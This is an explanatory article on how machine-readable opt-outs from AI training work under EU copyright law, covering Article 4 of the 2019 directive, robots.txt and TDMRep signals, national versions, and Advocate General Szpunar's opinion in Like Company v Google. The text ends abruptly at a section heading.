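# How legally binding machine-readable opt-outs from AI training work in practice

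## What is a machine-readable opt-out, and what makes it legally binding?

A machine-readable opt-out is a statement that software can process, in which a rightholder forbids others to copy a work for automated analysis. The rightholder is the person or company that owns the copyright in the work, or a related right such as that of a press publisher. The statement has legal force in the European Union, where the law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (TDM) unless the rightholder has opted out. TDM is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. AI developers rely on the TDM permission when they gather training material from the web.

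The rule dates from 2019, when the EU adopted *Directive (EU) 2019/790* on copyright in the digital single market. It refers to "reserving" rights, so lawyers often call the opt-out a rights reservation. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to identify and respect these opt-outs. Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a plain text file they have used since the 1990s to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

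### From the photograph to the model

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a harbour on her website. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, visits the site and downloads the image. The crawler's operator adds the image and its caption to a dataset of many millions of pictures. Months later, a company obtains the dataset and trains an image generator on it. The training software loads the pictures in batches, measures how far the model's output is from them, and slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters. It repeats this process until the results are good enough to sell.

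Copyright law applies at each step in this chain where somebody makes a copy. An EU directive of 2001 gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction, "temporary or permanent", "by any means and in any form". The crawler's download is a reproduction in this sense, as is the copy the company makes when it transfers the dataset to its own machines. The short-lived copy in a computer's memory during training is also, in principle, a reproduction. Converting the files to a common size or format can produce another copy. Some datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each company that wants to train on them has to download the pictures again, and copies them at that point.

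Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser) at the EU's Court of Justice, similarly concluded in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) that training a large language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction. He examined the stages before and during training separately from the trained model. It is harder to determine whether the finished model contains a copy of the harbour picture than whether somebody copied the picture before or during training.

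Some steps in the chain need no permission. Copyright does not protect facts, so anyone may record that the harbour has a red lighthouse. The 2001 directive also exempts certain temporary copies that form part of a technical process, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union kept that exemption available for text and data mining. But a dataset that sits on a disk for months is hard to describe as temporary. A developer needs a licence from the photographer or another exception for copies of that kind.

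### What Article 4 permits

Article 4 of the 2019 directive requires every member state to provide an exception for text and data mining (TDM). The exception covers "reproductions and extractions of lawfully accessible works" for TDM. Extraction is the equivalent of copying for the contents of a protected database. The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information. The definition gives patterns, trends and correlations only as examples, so other kinds of information count too. Article 4 does not specify who may use the exception. According to *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the exception therefore applies to any purpose, including commercial ones.

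The exception covers only copying and extraction. A company that published the photographer's picture in a downloadable dataset on a public website would be making the work available to the public. That is a separate exclusive right, and Article 4 provides no exception to it.

Lawful access is the first condition. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, treat content as lawfully accessible if it is freely available online or if a user reaches it through a subscription or an open access licence. The photographer's harbour picture, which is on an open web page, qualifies. Someone who broke into her password-protected client gallery could not rely on Article 4, whether or not she had opted out. Similarly, a chatbot that fetches a news article by getting around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall accesses it unlawfully, according to *Abogado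 General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on Szpunar's opinion.

The directive lets anyone who copies under the exception keep the copies "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining", but it sets no fixed period. German law requires the user to delete the copies once they are no longer needed for that purpose. That point is fairly clear when a company trains one model and then stops, but much less clear when it trains a new model every few months on the same stored collection, since it can argue that the mining never ends.

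The opt-out is in paragraph 3, under which the exception applies only if the rightholders have not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. The word "expressly" rules out an opt-out by silence, so the photographer cannot argue later that any reasonable person would have known she objected. The reservation also has to come from the rightholder, which is simple when she runs her own site but harder when an agency or a social network displays her pictures and controls all the technical settings.

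Article 4 of the directive and recital 18 differ on whether an opt-out must be machine-readable. Article 4 uses the words "such as" to present machine-readable means as one example of an appropriate way to reserve rights. Recital 18 is stricter for content made publicly available online, where "it should only be considered appropriate" to reserve rights by machine-readable means. A recital guides the interpretation of an article and cannot override it, but most lawyers read the two together and treat machine-readability as a requirement for online works. For anything else, such as a printed book that somebody scans, rightsholders can reserve their rights under recital 18 by contract or unilateral declaration.

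The same recital gives two examples of machine-readable means, "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". Metadata is information about a file in a fixed format, such as the copyright field in an image file, and software has processed it for decades. Terms and conditions are ordinary prose, usually on a separate page that a crawler looking for images has no reason to open. When the directive was adopted, hardly any crawler could have determined from such a page whether its owner objected to TDM. Language models can now do so fairly well, but courts disagree about whether this makes plain prose machine-readable. The directive defines TDM but does not define "machine-readable".

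Recital 18 also lets rightholders "apply measures" to ensure that others respect their reservations. The photographer may therefore publish an opt-out and also configure her server to block the crawlers she knows about. The opt-out affects only TDM.

### The exception that a rightholder cannot switch off

Article 3 of the directive contains a second TDM exception, for scientific research. It covers research organisations, such as universities and research institutes, and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives. They too need lawful access, but Article 3 has no opt-out, and Article 4 does not affect Article 3. If a university downloads the harbour picture for a research project, the photographer's opt-out has no effect on that copy.

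A rightholder also cannot use a contract to prevent the TDM that Article 3 permits. Article 7 makes any contractual term that contradicts Article 3 unenforceable, so a database publisher cannot forbid such TDM in a university's subscription terms. Article 7 does not mention Article 4, so contracts can still exclude commercial TDM. Against research users, rightholders may only take measures that protect the security and integrity of networks and databases, such as checking that a visitor has lawful access, and these must be proportionate to the risk. Researchers may also keep their copies longer than Article 4 would allow, including to verify results, provided that they store them securely.

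This makes the directive's definition of "research organisation" important. The body must either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It falls outside the definition if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Universities can still partner with companies within these limits. Some member states went further than the directive. Under the Polish statute, researchers lose the exception if they copy for direct or indirect financial gain (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o prawie autorskim i prawach pokrewnych*, 2024).

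Neither exception entitles the photographer to payment, so if she does not opt out, she has no claim to a fee when somebody mines her work under Article 4. In recital 17, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reasoned that an exception "limited to entities carrying out scientific research" would do rightholders minimal harm. They concluded that member states should not provide compensation for uses under the directive's "text and data mining exceptions", a plural that covers both articles. Their reasoning fits Article 3 but hardly fits Article 4, which is open to any company. The mismatch may be a drafting accident, since Article 4 was added late in the negotiations, following a Dutch proposal.

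### How a voluntary signal becomes binding

Under the photographer's exclusive right of reproduction, a company needs a licence to copy her picture. Article 4 suspends that requirement for TDM, and a valid opt-out restores it. A lawsuit would run roughly as follows. She claims that the company copied her picture without permission, the company pleads the TDM exception, and she points to the opt-out that was on her site when the crawler came. If the court finds the opt-out valid, the defence fails, and the copy is an ordinary infringement unless the company has a licence or can rely on another exception, such as the one for research.

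In Germany, a photographer sued the organisation behind an image dataset over a picture it had downloaded. The reservation of rights was clear to a human reader, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that the organisation was entitled to download the picture because the reservation was not machine-readable (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). The court also relied on the German research exception, and it left open how to treat later AI training.

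What such a signal looks like is easiest to see in a robots.txt file. Here is one with four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names a crawler, GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second line specifies what that crawler should not fetch. Rules match the beginning of a path, and every path begins with a slash, so a single slash covers the whole site. The third line starts a new group, and its asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. Under the fourth line, those crawlers should stay out of the "drafts" folder but may fetch everything else, because anything a rule does not forbid is allowed.

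The file thus keeps one company's crawler away from the harbour picture and lets in all the others, including CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl. Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, is the main source of web data for training AI models. A developer could therefore get the picture from Common Crawl, whose crawler the photographer never mentioned. The four lines also contain no reference to copyright, TDM or any particular work. A site owner might write the same lines to save on server costs, and one has to infer from the name GPTBot that the objection concerns AI.

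*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the technical rules. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's common protocols. Martijn Koster devised the original version in 1994. The file must be at the top level of the site and be named exactly "robots.txt". If it does not exist, a crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails to answer because of an error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers should not normally rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so a new line may take a day to have any effect.

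The terms "must" and "should" describe what a crawler has to do to conform to the standard, but the standard doesn't require anyone to conform. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization", and they advise anyone who needs real protection to use passwords or a similar security measure. A crawler that ignores the file will receive the picture from the server like any other visitor, without its operator having to bypass any technical barrier.

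Copyright law makes an opt-out binding. Under Article 4, an opt-out is valid if the rightholder has used a signal to reserve TDM expressly and in an appropriate manner, even if the engineers who designed the signal never meant it to be compulsory. The developer then needs a licence to copy the work, and copying without one exposes the developer to a claim for infringement. In a country whose law attaches no consequence to the signal, it is only a request. Because the legal test concerns the meaning and form of the reservation, complying with the technical standard does not by itself make an opt-out valid. A correctly formed robots.txt may still fail to reserve the relevant use, as the four-line example does for every crawler except one.

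The photographer has to act first under this arrangement, and some lawyers object to this on principle. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to protect works automatically, without any formality such as registration. Bersh, in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that the TDM exception reverses this principle, since an author who takes no technical step loses control over copying for TDM. Defenders of the directive can reply that the convention also allows exceptions to the reproduction right, and that a state free to adopt an exception with no opt-out can surely adopt a milder one. That reply is strong only if the convention would permit the unconditional exception, which is far from obvious for commercial mining of the entire web. Even if the treaty argument fails, the objection has practical force, because a person who has never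 heard of robots.txt has the same copyright as a large publisher but much less chance of protecting it from a crawler.

### Five national versions

An EU directive requires member states to change their own laws, so the photographer and the company would argue in court about a national statute. The states did not copy Article 4 word for word, and the five national versions Lawenda compared differ on the form of the opt-out.

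| Country | Provision, with the year it took effect | Condition for works available online |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Copyright Act, section 44b(3), 2021 | Effective only in machine-readable form |
| Poland | Copyright Act, Article 26³(2), 2024 | Express, in a machine-readable format as defined in the open data act, together with metadata |
| Czech Republic | Copyright Act, section 39c(2), 2023 | Express, in an appropriate manner, by machine-readable means |
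| Hungary | Copyright Act, section 35/A(1)(b), 2021 | Objection in advance, in an appropriate manner and in machine-readable form |
| Slovakia | Copyright Act, section 51c(1), 2022 | Express; no particular form |

The German legislature explicitly adopted the stricter reading of recital 18. In the translation in Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, a reservation for online works "is effective only if it is made in a machine-readable format". But *Text and Data Mining Reservation*, by the German law firm JBB, points out that the legislature also assumed a reservation could appear in a site's terms of use or its imprint, the page on which German websites identify their owner. German law therefore contains the same tension as recital 18, and JBB sees no consensus on what "machine-readable" means.

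Poland's version is the most demanding as written. It takes its definition of a machine-readable format from a law on the reuse of public-sector information and adds the words "wraz z metadanymi" (together with metadata). It is uncertain whether the four lines of a robots.txt file satisfy that addition, because the file itself could count as metadata about the site, or the wording could be read to require a label attached to each work. The Hungarian version states explicitly that the objection must precede the use, which the other texts only imply. An opt-out that the photographer adds today would not make last year's download unlawful.

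At the other end, a Slovak rightholder could argue from the statute that a sentence under the picture is enough. Lawenda adds that one has to read the Slovak text in line with the directive, and national courts must indeed interpret their own law consistently with EU law as far as the national wording permits. That duty should bring the five versions closer together over time, but it requires an authoritative interpretation of the directive.

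### Who decides what the directive means

That task belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. A national court that is unsure of the meaning of EU law it has to apply can suspend its case and send questions to the Court of Justice, a step called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court of Justice answers the questions, and the national court must then decide the dispute in line with the answers. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), a press release on a different copyright case. One ruling can therefore settle a point for photographers and developers in every member state.

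In many cases an Advocate General first publishes an opinion that proposes a solution "in complete independence". The judges then begin their deliberations and may follow all, part or none of it. The opinion is often a good guide to the result, but it is not binding, so a developer who treated it as settled law would be taking a risk.

Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 in the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, had sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and a Budapest court referred four questions, two about the chatbot's answers and two about training. None concerns the form an opt-out must take, so the judgment, still pending in early December 2026, may leave the meaning of "machine-readable" to national courts for now. Szpunar advised the Court to declare the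 training questions inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He still answered them for completeness. According to the Court's summary, he concluded that the TDM exception, as a general rule, permits the use of protected works to train a large language model.

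## Does the EU exception cover the training of AI models at all?

Opt-outs matter for AI training only if the TDM exception covers training. If it does, developers may copy the photographer's harbour picture without asking until she objects, and the opt-out is her main means of refusal. If it does not, developers need permission for every protected work they copy, whether or not she has an opt-out in her robots.txt file. A court could also decide that the exception covers the copies developers make before and during training but not a copy that remains in the finished model.

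The 2019 directive does not mention AI training. Lawyers were still debating in July 2025 whether its exceptions cover it, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on public law. Two detailed answers have appeared since then, one from a Munich court in November 2025, in a dispute over song lyrics, and one from Advocate General Szpunar a year later, in Like Company's case against Google.

### The dolphin article and the four questions

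Like Company earns its money from advertisements on its web portals. One portal, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. On 21 July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary of the article in Hungarian. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the answer described a special pool, 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and critics who feared the dolphins would not adapt, although neither the pool nor the critics appeared in the article.

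The company sued in Budapest over Google's conduct between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's language models on its articles and repeatedly reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. It relies on the press publishers' right created by Article 15 of the 2019 directive, not on copyright in the articles. That right lets publishers established in the EU control the reproduction and making available of their press publications, but only for "online use" by providers of online services, a limit that became important later in the case.

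The Budapest court referred its questions to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. In simplified form, they are:

1. Does a chatbot's provider communicate a press publication to the public when an answer contains text partly identical to it?
2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction, given that the model learns by observing and matching linguistic patterns?
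3. If so, does the TDM exception permit that reproduction?
4. Does the provider reproduce a press publication when a user asks about it and the answer contains all or part of its text?

The Court examined them at a six-hour hearing, as IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026) reports.

### Why the Court may not answer on training

National courts may refer only questions whose answers they need to decide the dispute before them. Szpunar considered the two training questions hypothetical for two reasons. The case lacked evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he reasoned that training, which uses stored copies out of public view, is not an online use of a press publication. Like Company's only right is limited to online uses, so it would not cover training even if the company proved that Google had trained on its articles. An author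 suing under ordinary copyright would not face this second obstacle, because the general reproduction right does not require the use to be online.

If the judges agree, their ruling will deal with chatbot answers and leave the question of training open. Szpunar gave his views on training anyway, but wrote that on the hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only", and he reserved the right to refine it in future cases. The opinion does not bind the Court, and its part on training is a weaker guide to the judgment than the rest because the judges may never reach that subject.

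Some academics would welcome a narrow ruling. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that takes no funding or instructions from interested parties, urged caution in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* and called the reference "factually murky". The concern is reasonable, because a ruling on training in general would affect image generators, scientific models and small European developers, and the judges would have to write it without evidence of what Google did with a single article. The society also warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy in which non-European multinationals rent out AI systems under licence deals, while creators still lack control over their works and a fair share of the revenue.

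### Is training a form of text and data mining?

Szpunar's provisional view is that training involves reproduction but that the TDM exception generally covers it. He reached the second conclusion by interpreting the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, as is usual for EU legislation. Lawyers had disagreed on both points long before his opinion.

Training looks much like the search for patterns in the directive's definition of TDM, because the software calculates which words or shapes tend to occur together. Opponents answer that the developer wants a machine that can make pictures like the photographer's, rather than information about her picture, and that the patterns it extracts include her manner of expression, which is what copyright protects. But the definition does not restrict how the information is later used, and it also covers information other than patterns. The wording supports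 the view that the exception covers training, even if the legislators of 2019 were mostly thinking of less capable software.

The context includes the AI Act, whose duty to respect opt-outs would be strange if Article 4 never applied to training. Critics of this argument point out that a regulation from 2024 cannot change what a directive from 2019 permits. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the AI Act's reference to the directive "inadequate" in a draft report in June 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* His complaint works better as an argument for changing the law than as an interpretation of the current one. The legislators who wrote the AI Act plainly assumed that the exception could cover training, and a court is unlikely to ignore that.

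As for the exception's purpose, recital 18 of the directive mentions developing new applications and technologies and encouraging innovation in the private sector. This supports reading the exception as one that commercial developers can use, but it does not show how much harm to authors the legislators were willing to accept.

### The three-step test

Even if training is TDM, it must also pass the three-step test, an old requirement of international copyright law that Article 7(2) of the directive applies to both TDM exceptions. An exception may apply only in "certain special cases", must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. If any one of these conditions is not met, the exception does not apply. *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* describes Article 7(2) as a "backdoor"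 through which a court could exclude generative AI from the exception.

IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that no TDM exception covers all of AI training in every case, and that the three-step test would not allow one that did. Szpunar disagreed that the test requires a narrower reading of Article 4. He considered each step and found it satisfied.

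To count as a special case, an exception normally has to be clearly defined and limited in scope. Article 4 may be too broad, because anyone may use it for any purpose on almost everything openly available online. However, it permits only copying and extraction for text and data mining, and only when the user has lawful access and the rightholder has not opted out. Szpunar accepted it as a special case.

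**Normal exploitation.** This step protects the ways rightholders ordinarily earn money from a work. Their strongest evidence is that some developers already pay for training material. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Szpunar acknowledged a market for training licences. If selling these licences is now a normal way to exploit a photo archive, free copying seems to conflict with it. But the argument is partly circular, because developers have less reason to buy licences if the law does not require them. A court therefore cannot conclude that the law must protect the market just because it exists.

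A second objection is about substitution. A model trained on thousands of harbour pictures can produce new ones at almost no cost, and these compete with the photographer's work even when they copy none of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* argues that this harm belongs under the normal exploitation step, because that step is about economic competition. Szpunar found no conflict with normal exploitation and, as Schrepel reports, wrote that copyright does not protect against competition as such. That principle certainly holds for another photographer who has studied her pictures. It is less convincing for a company that had to copy the pictures to build the competing product, and at a scale no photographer could match.

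The last step, on unreasonable prejudice, permits some harm to rightholders if it is proportionate to what the exception achieves. Szpunar recognised that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but also that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, which is plausible for a dataset with billions of pages and unknown owners. In his view, the prejudice was not unreasonable. He added that a tariff can be preferable to separate licences where transaction costs are high. The directive currently provides for no such payment, but people who want the EU to introduce one could cite his remark.

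*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, supports the opt-out model on economic grounds. Biga argues that requiring a licence for every item would block developers' access to data, while an unrestricted exception would leave creators without control. He adds that copyright would still apply to what a trained model produces. This addresses concerns about copied pictures but not about cheap competing ones, which may infringe nobody's rights.

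Defenders of the exception rely heavily on the argument that it cannot conflict with a work's normal exploitation if the rightholder can opt out and then sell a licence. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* calls this the "opt-out fallacy", because individual authors may lack the technical means to opt out, an opt-out does not affect works already in training sets, and training may take place across borders. These objections make the legality of the exception depend on how well opt-outs work in practice. If most rightholders cannot use them, or developers routinely ignore them, the argument that the exception leaves the licensing market intact is much weaker.

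### What Szpunar says about opt-outs

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would permit training only if it meets Article 4's two conditions, lawful access and respect for opt-outs. He reads the first condition as ruling out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and any circumvention of technical protection.

On the second condition, he names robots.txt as a common way to opt out and mentions Google-Extended, a name that website owners can put in that file to address Google's AI products. He would even accept a reservation in a website's terms of use, provided that current crawlers can reliably understand it. He thinks uniform standards would be ideal and are on their way.

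Under the proviso about crawlers, whether a prose opt-out is valid depends on the state of technology, so a sentence that was ineffective in 2021 may be effective in 2026. Szpunar's approach helps authors who know nothing about file formats, but it gives developers less certainty than a fixed list of signals would. It also doesn't settle whose crawlers set the standard. A large AI company can run every page of legal text through a language model, but a small research start-up may find that too expensive.

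A rightholder also needs to know whether developers have complied. Szpunar refers here to the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The case shows why he had to address this, as Like Company had difficulty connecting its articles to Gemini's training.

### When the model can recite the work

The Munich Regional Court took a different approach in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued over nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions about them. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for the answers they request.

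The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and found that OpenAI's models had memorised them. It held that this was reproduction even though nobody could find a file containing the song in the model. The law covers copies "in any form", and it was enough that a person could use technical means to make the lyrics perceptible again. It made no difference that the model expresses its knowledge as probabilities.

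OpenAI relied on the German version of the TDM exception. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble training material, such as when a developer converts a text into another format or loads it into working memory, because these copies serve the analysis that follows. It found that the memorised lyrics did not serve that analysis and so fell outside the exception. The court reasoned that legislators had allowed TDM without payment because extracting information from a work does not by itself interfere with the author's economic interests, whereas a complete copy in a model does. It also refused to extend the exception by analogy, and it held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers because the users had entered only simple prompts.

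If the exception does not cover a copy, it does not matter whether the author validly opted out. A songwriter who never reserved any rights can therefore object to memorised lyrics under the Munich court's reasoning. This helps authors whose work appears on thousands of websites, because repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. The photographer's harbour picture may occur only once in a dataset of billions. She probably cannot extract it from the finished model, so she still depends on her opt-out to prevent the earlier copies.

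The Munich judgment and Szpunar's opinion are largely compatible. Under both, the copies made for training can fall under the exception, and the Hamburg appeal court took the same view of the image dataset in *Kneschke v LAION*. To follow both, a developer would have to respect opt-outs when collecting material, then take steps to stop the model from memorising what remains, for example by removing duplicates.

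The Munich decision came from a court of first instance and was not final when issued. An appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, which can reconsider whether parameters contain a copy at all. Either court could also refer questions to the Court of Justice. Unlike Like Company's case, such a referral would concern works that a developer had demonstrably used for training.

### Grounding falls under other rules

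A chatbot can use the dolphin article even if no model was trained on it. In grounding, the system fetches current web pages when a user asks a question, adds their text to the model's input, and generates an answer from it. This does not change the model's parameters, so Szpunar treated grounding separately from training and made it the main subject of his opinion.

He classified grounding as an online use of a press publication, because the chatbot's provider takes the article from the publisher's website and uses it in a service for the public. That brings in the press publishers' right. The right protects the article's form of expression but not the news in it, so Gemini may report that a singer wants dolphins in Lake Balaton. Szpunar would find a relevant reproduction in either of two situations:

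- The chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall or an effective barrier against scraping.
- The answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The provider also makes the article available to the public if its expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent them credibly and effectively. He was not persuaded by Like Company's example. The invented pool in Gemini's answer made it a poor summary, but also made it hard to argue that Gemini had reproduced the article's expression.

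Google argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly consent to this use. Szpunar rejected the argument because the bots that collect pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search engines, and Google uses the same bots for both. Blocking them, he wrote, "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its site open so that readers can find it, without consenting to chatbot answers. Two weeks later, in a case about a Belgian law on payments to publishers, he gave a similar reason for protecting them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his view, when an online service reuses an article that the publisher has already put online, that use is a separate act under the publisher's exclusive right.

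Suppose a newspaper's opt-out reads only "no AI training". Under Szpunar's approach, this neither permits nor prohibits grounding. The newspaper can still sue over answers that replace its articles, but a chatbot may fetch an open page and restate its facts in new words. To keep the chatbot out altogether, the newspaper needs an effective access barrier. A line in robots.txt probably falls short because it does not physically block bots, although the opinion's wider reference to measures against scraping leaves room for argument.

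The choice of signal also affects which uses a publisher refuses. Google-Extended covers the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, which generate answers within Google Search. A joint robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect covers only training, as Cornelißen notes. A publisher that wants to refuse both training and grounding therefore has to state both.

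The press publishers' right does not cover very short extracts, and it expires two years after publication. The photographer with her own website has no press publication to protect, so she would have to rely on ordinary copyright if a chatbot fetched and displayed her harbour picture.

### Can publishers say no in practice?

Szpunar believed his solution struck a fair balance, partly because it would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers who can withhold their articles should be able to sell access.

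Schrepel, who studies the opinion from a competition law perspective, thinks this premise is wrong. He counts 34 points in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and Szpunar cites none of them. Schrepel argues that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if negotiations fail. A publisher that blocks Google's bot risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article.

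Szpunar himself described the publisher's side of this problem when he rejected implicit consent. If the threat of disappearing from search is serious enough to explain why publishers leave their sites open, it probably also weakens them in negotiations. His premise is more plausible when the chatbot company has no search engine, or when the publisher has reporting that no competitor can replace. A small portal that covers Lake Balaton is in a much worse position.

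Schrepel's objection is weaker for Gemini's training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse without leaving Google Search. It is considerably stronger for AI answers inside the search engine. The European Commission has treated the issue as open. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire on Google's opt-out for AI search features, with replies due by 28 August 2026. If publishers cannot afford to opt out, competition law may have to provide the protection that Szpunar expects from bargaining.

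## Which signals exist, and what can each of them say?

A newspaper that lives on advertising needs search engines to send it readers, but may not want AI companies to train models on its articles. To opt out under Article 4, it has to express this position in a form that software can process, and most available forms can express only part of it.

*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) names five properties that a signal needs before software can act on it without human help: discoverability, parseability, interpretability, actionability and verifiability. Vaughan wrote the paper at Common Crawl, whose crawler has to deal with these signals. Finding and parsing a signal is usually easy, because a crawler's operator knows where robots.txt is and how to split it into rules. Interpreting it is harder, because the operator has to work out which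 uses the publisher means to refuse.

### Lists of crawler names

The oldest method is to admit some crawlers in robots.txt and exclude others. It works as long as a company runs separate crawlers for separate purposes. Alongside GPTBot, OpenAI runs OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search function and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages at a user's request, and Euronews (2024) reported that websites can block each of the three by name. The newspaper could therefore write:

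```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first group blocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, Common Crawl's crawler, and a Google name that works differently from the rest. The second group allows all other crawlers, including those of search engines.

Reuters takes this approach, according to *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt*, a guide by ScrapingBee, which sells web-scraping tools. Such a file doesn't state the purpose, so the newspaper has to approximate its intention with a list of companies, and the list is out of date as soon as somebody launches a new crawler. It could instead block everyone except the search engines it knows. That would keep out unknown AI crawlers, but also new search engines, libraries and price-comparison services that it might have welcomed.

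A rule for a named crawler can also cover other crawlers unintentionally. ScrapingBee tried two robots.txt parsers, and both applied a rule for a short name to any crawler whose name began with it. A new crawler called "ExampleBot-Research" may therefore get the permission that the newspaper gave to ExampleBot.

### Google-Extended, a name without a crawler

A publisher can't opt out of only one use by naming a crawler in robots.txt if the company uses that crawler for several purposes, as Google does with Googlebot. Google therefore provides a control token called Google-Extended. It appears in robots.txt like a crawler's name, but no crawler visits under it. Googlebot still downloads the newspaper's article, and Google then checks the rule for Google-Extended to decide what it may do with the copy.

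The token lets the newspaper opt out of Gemini's training and stay in Google Search, but it also controls some of Gemini's grounding. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, found no way in Google's crawler documentation to refuse training and keep grounding, so a newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles has to accept training as well.

AI Overviews and AI Mode have their own switch in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that this switch has no effect on training. The newspaper therefore has to state its wishes to Google in two places, and nobody outside Google can read the Search Console setting.

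### One number for all text and data mining

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) takes its central concept straight from EU law. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body for the web, developed it with European publishers, although reports by such groups are not official standards of the consortium. A rightholder sets a value called "tdm-reservation" to 1 to reserve TDM rights, or to 0 to leave them unreserved. There are three ways to publish the value on a website:

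- **A file** at the fixed address `/.well-known/tdmrep.json`, with rules for different parts of the site.
- **An HTTP header**, a line that the server sends along with each page or file. This also works for images and PDFs.
- **A meta tag** in the code of a single web page, which an author can sometimes add without access to the server.

In the file, the newspaper's opt-out would look like this:

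```
[
  {
    "location": "/*",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://newspaper.example/policy.json"
  }
]
```

The last entry, which is optional, links to a policy where the newspaper can name a licensing contact and set conditions for particular uses.

*Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the European think tank Open Future's answers to a European Commission survey, credits TDMRep with "a clear legal anchoring" because the protocol refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but criticises its limited granularity. In the newspaper's example, the value 1 refuses all TDM, including training, and building a search index also involves automated text analysis. The newspaper probably won't vanish from search results, because a search engine can argue that the newspaper consents to indexing in some other way, for instance by admitting Googlebot in robots.txt.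 But the signal doesn't convey the newspaper's permission for search unless the crawler's operator also retrieves the linked policy and can interpret it.

### Signals that name the purpose

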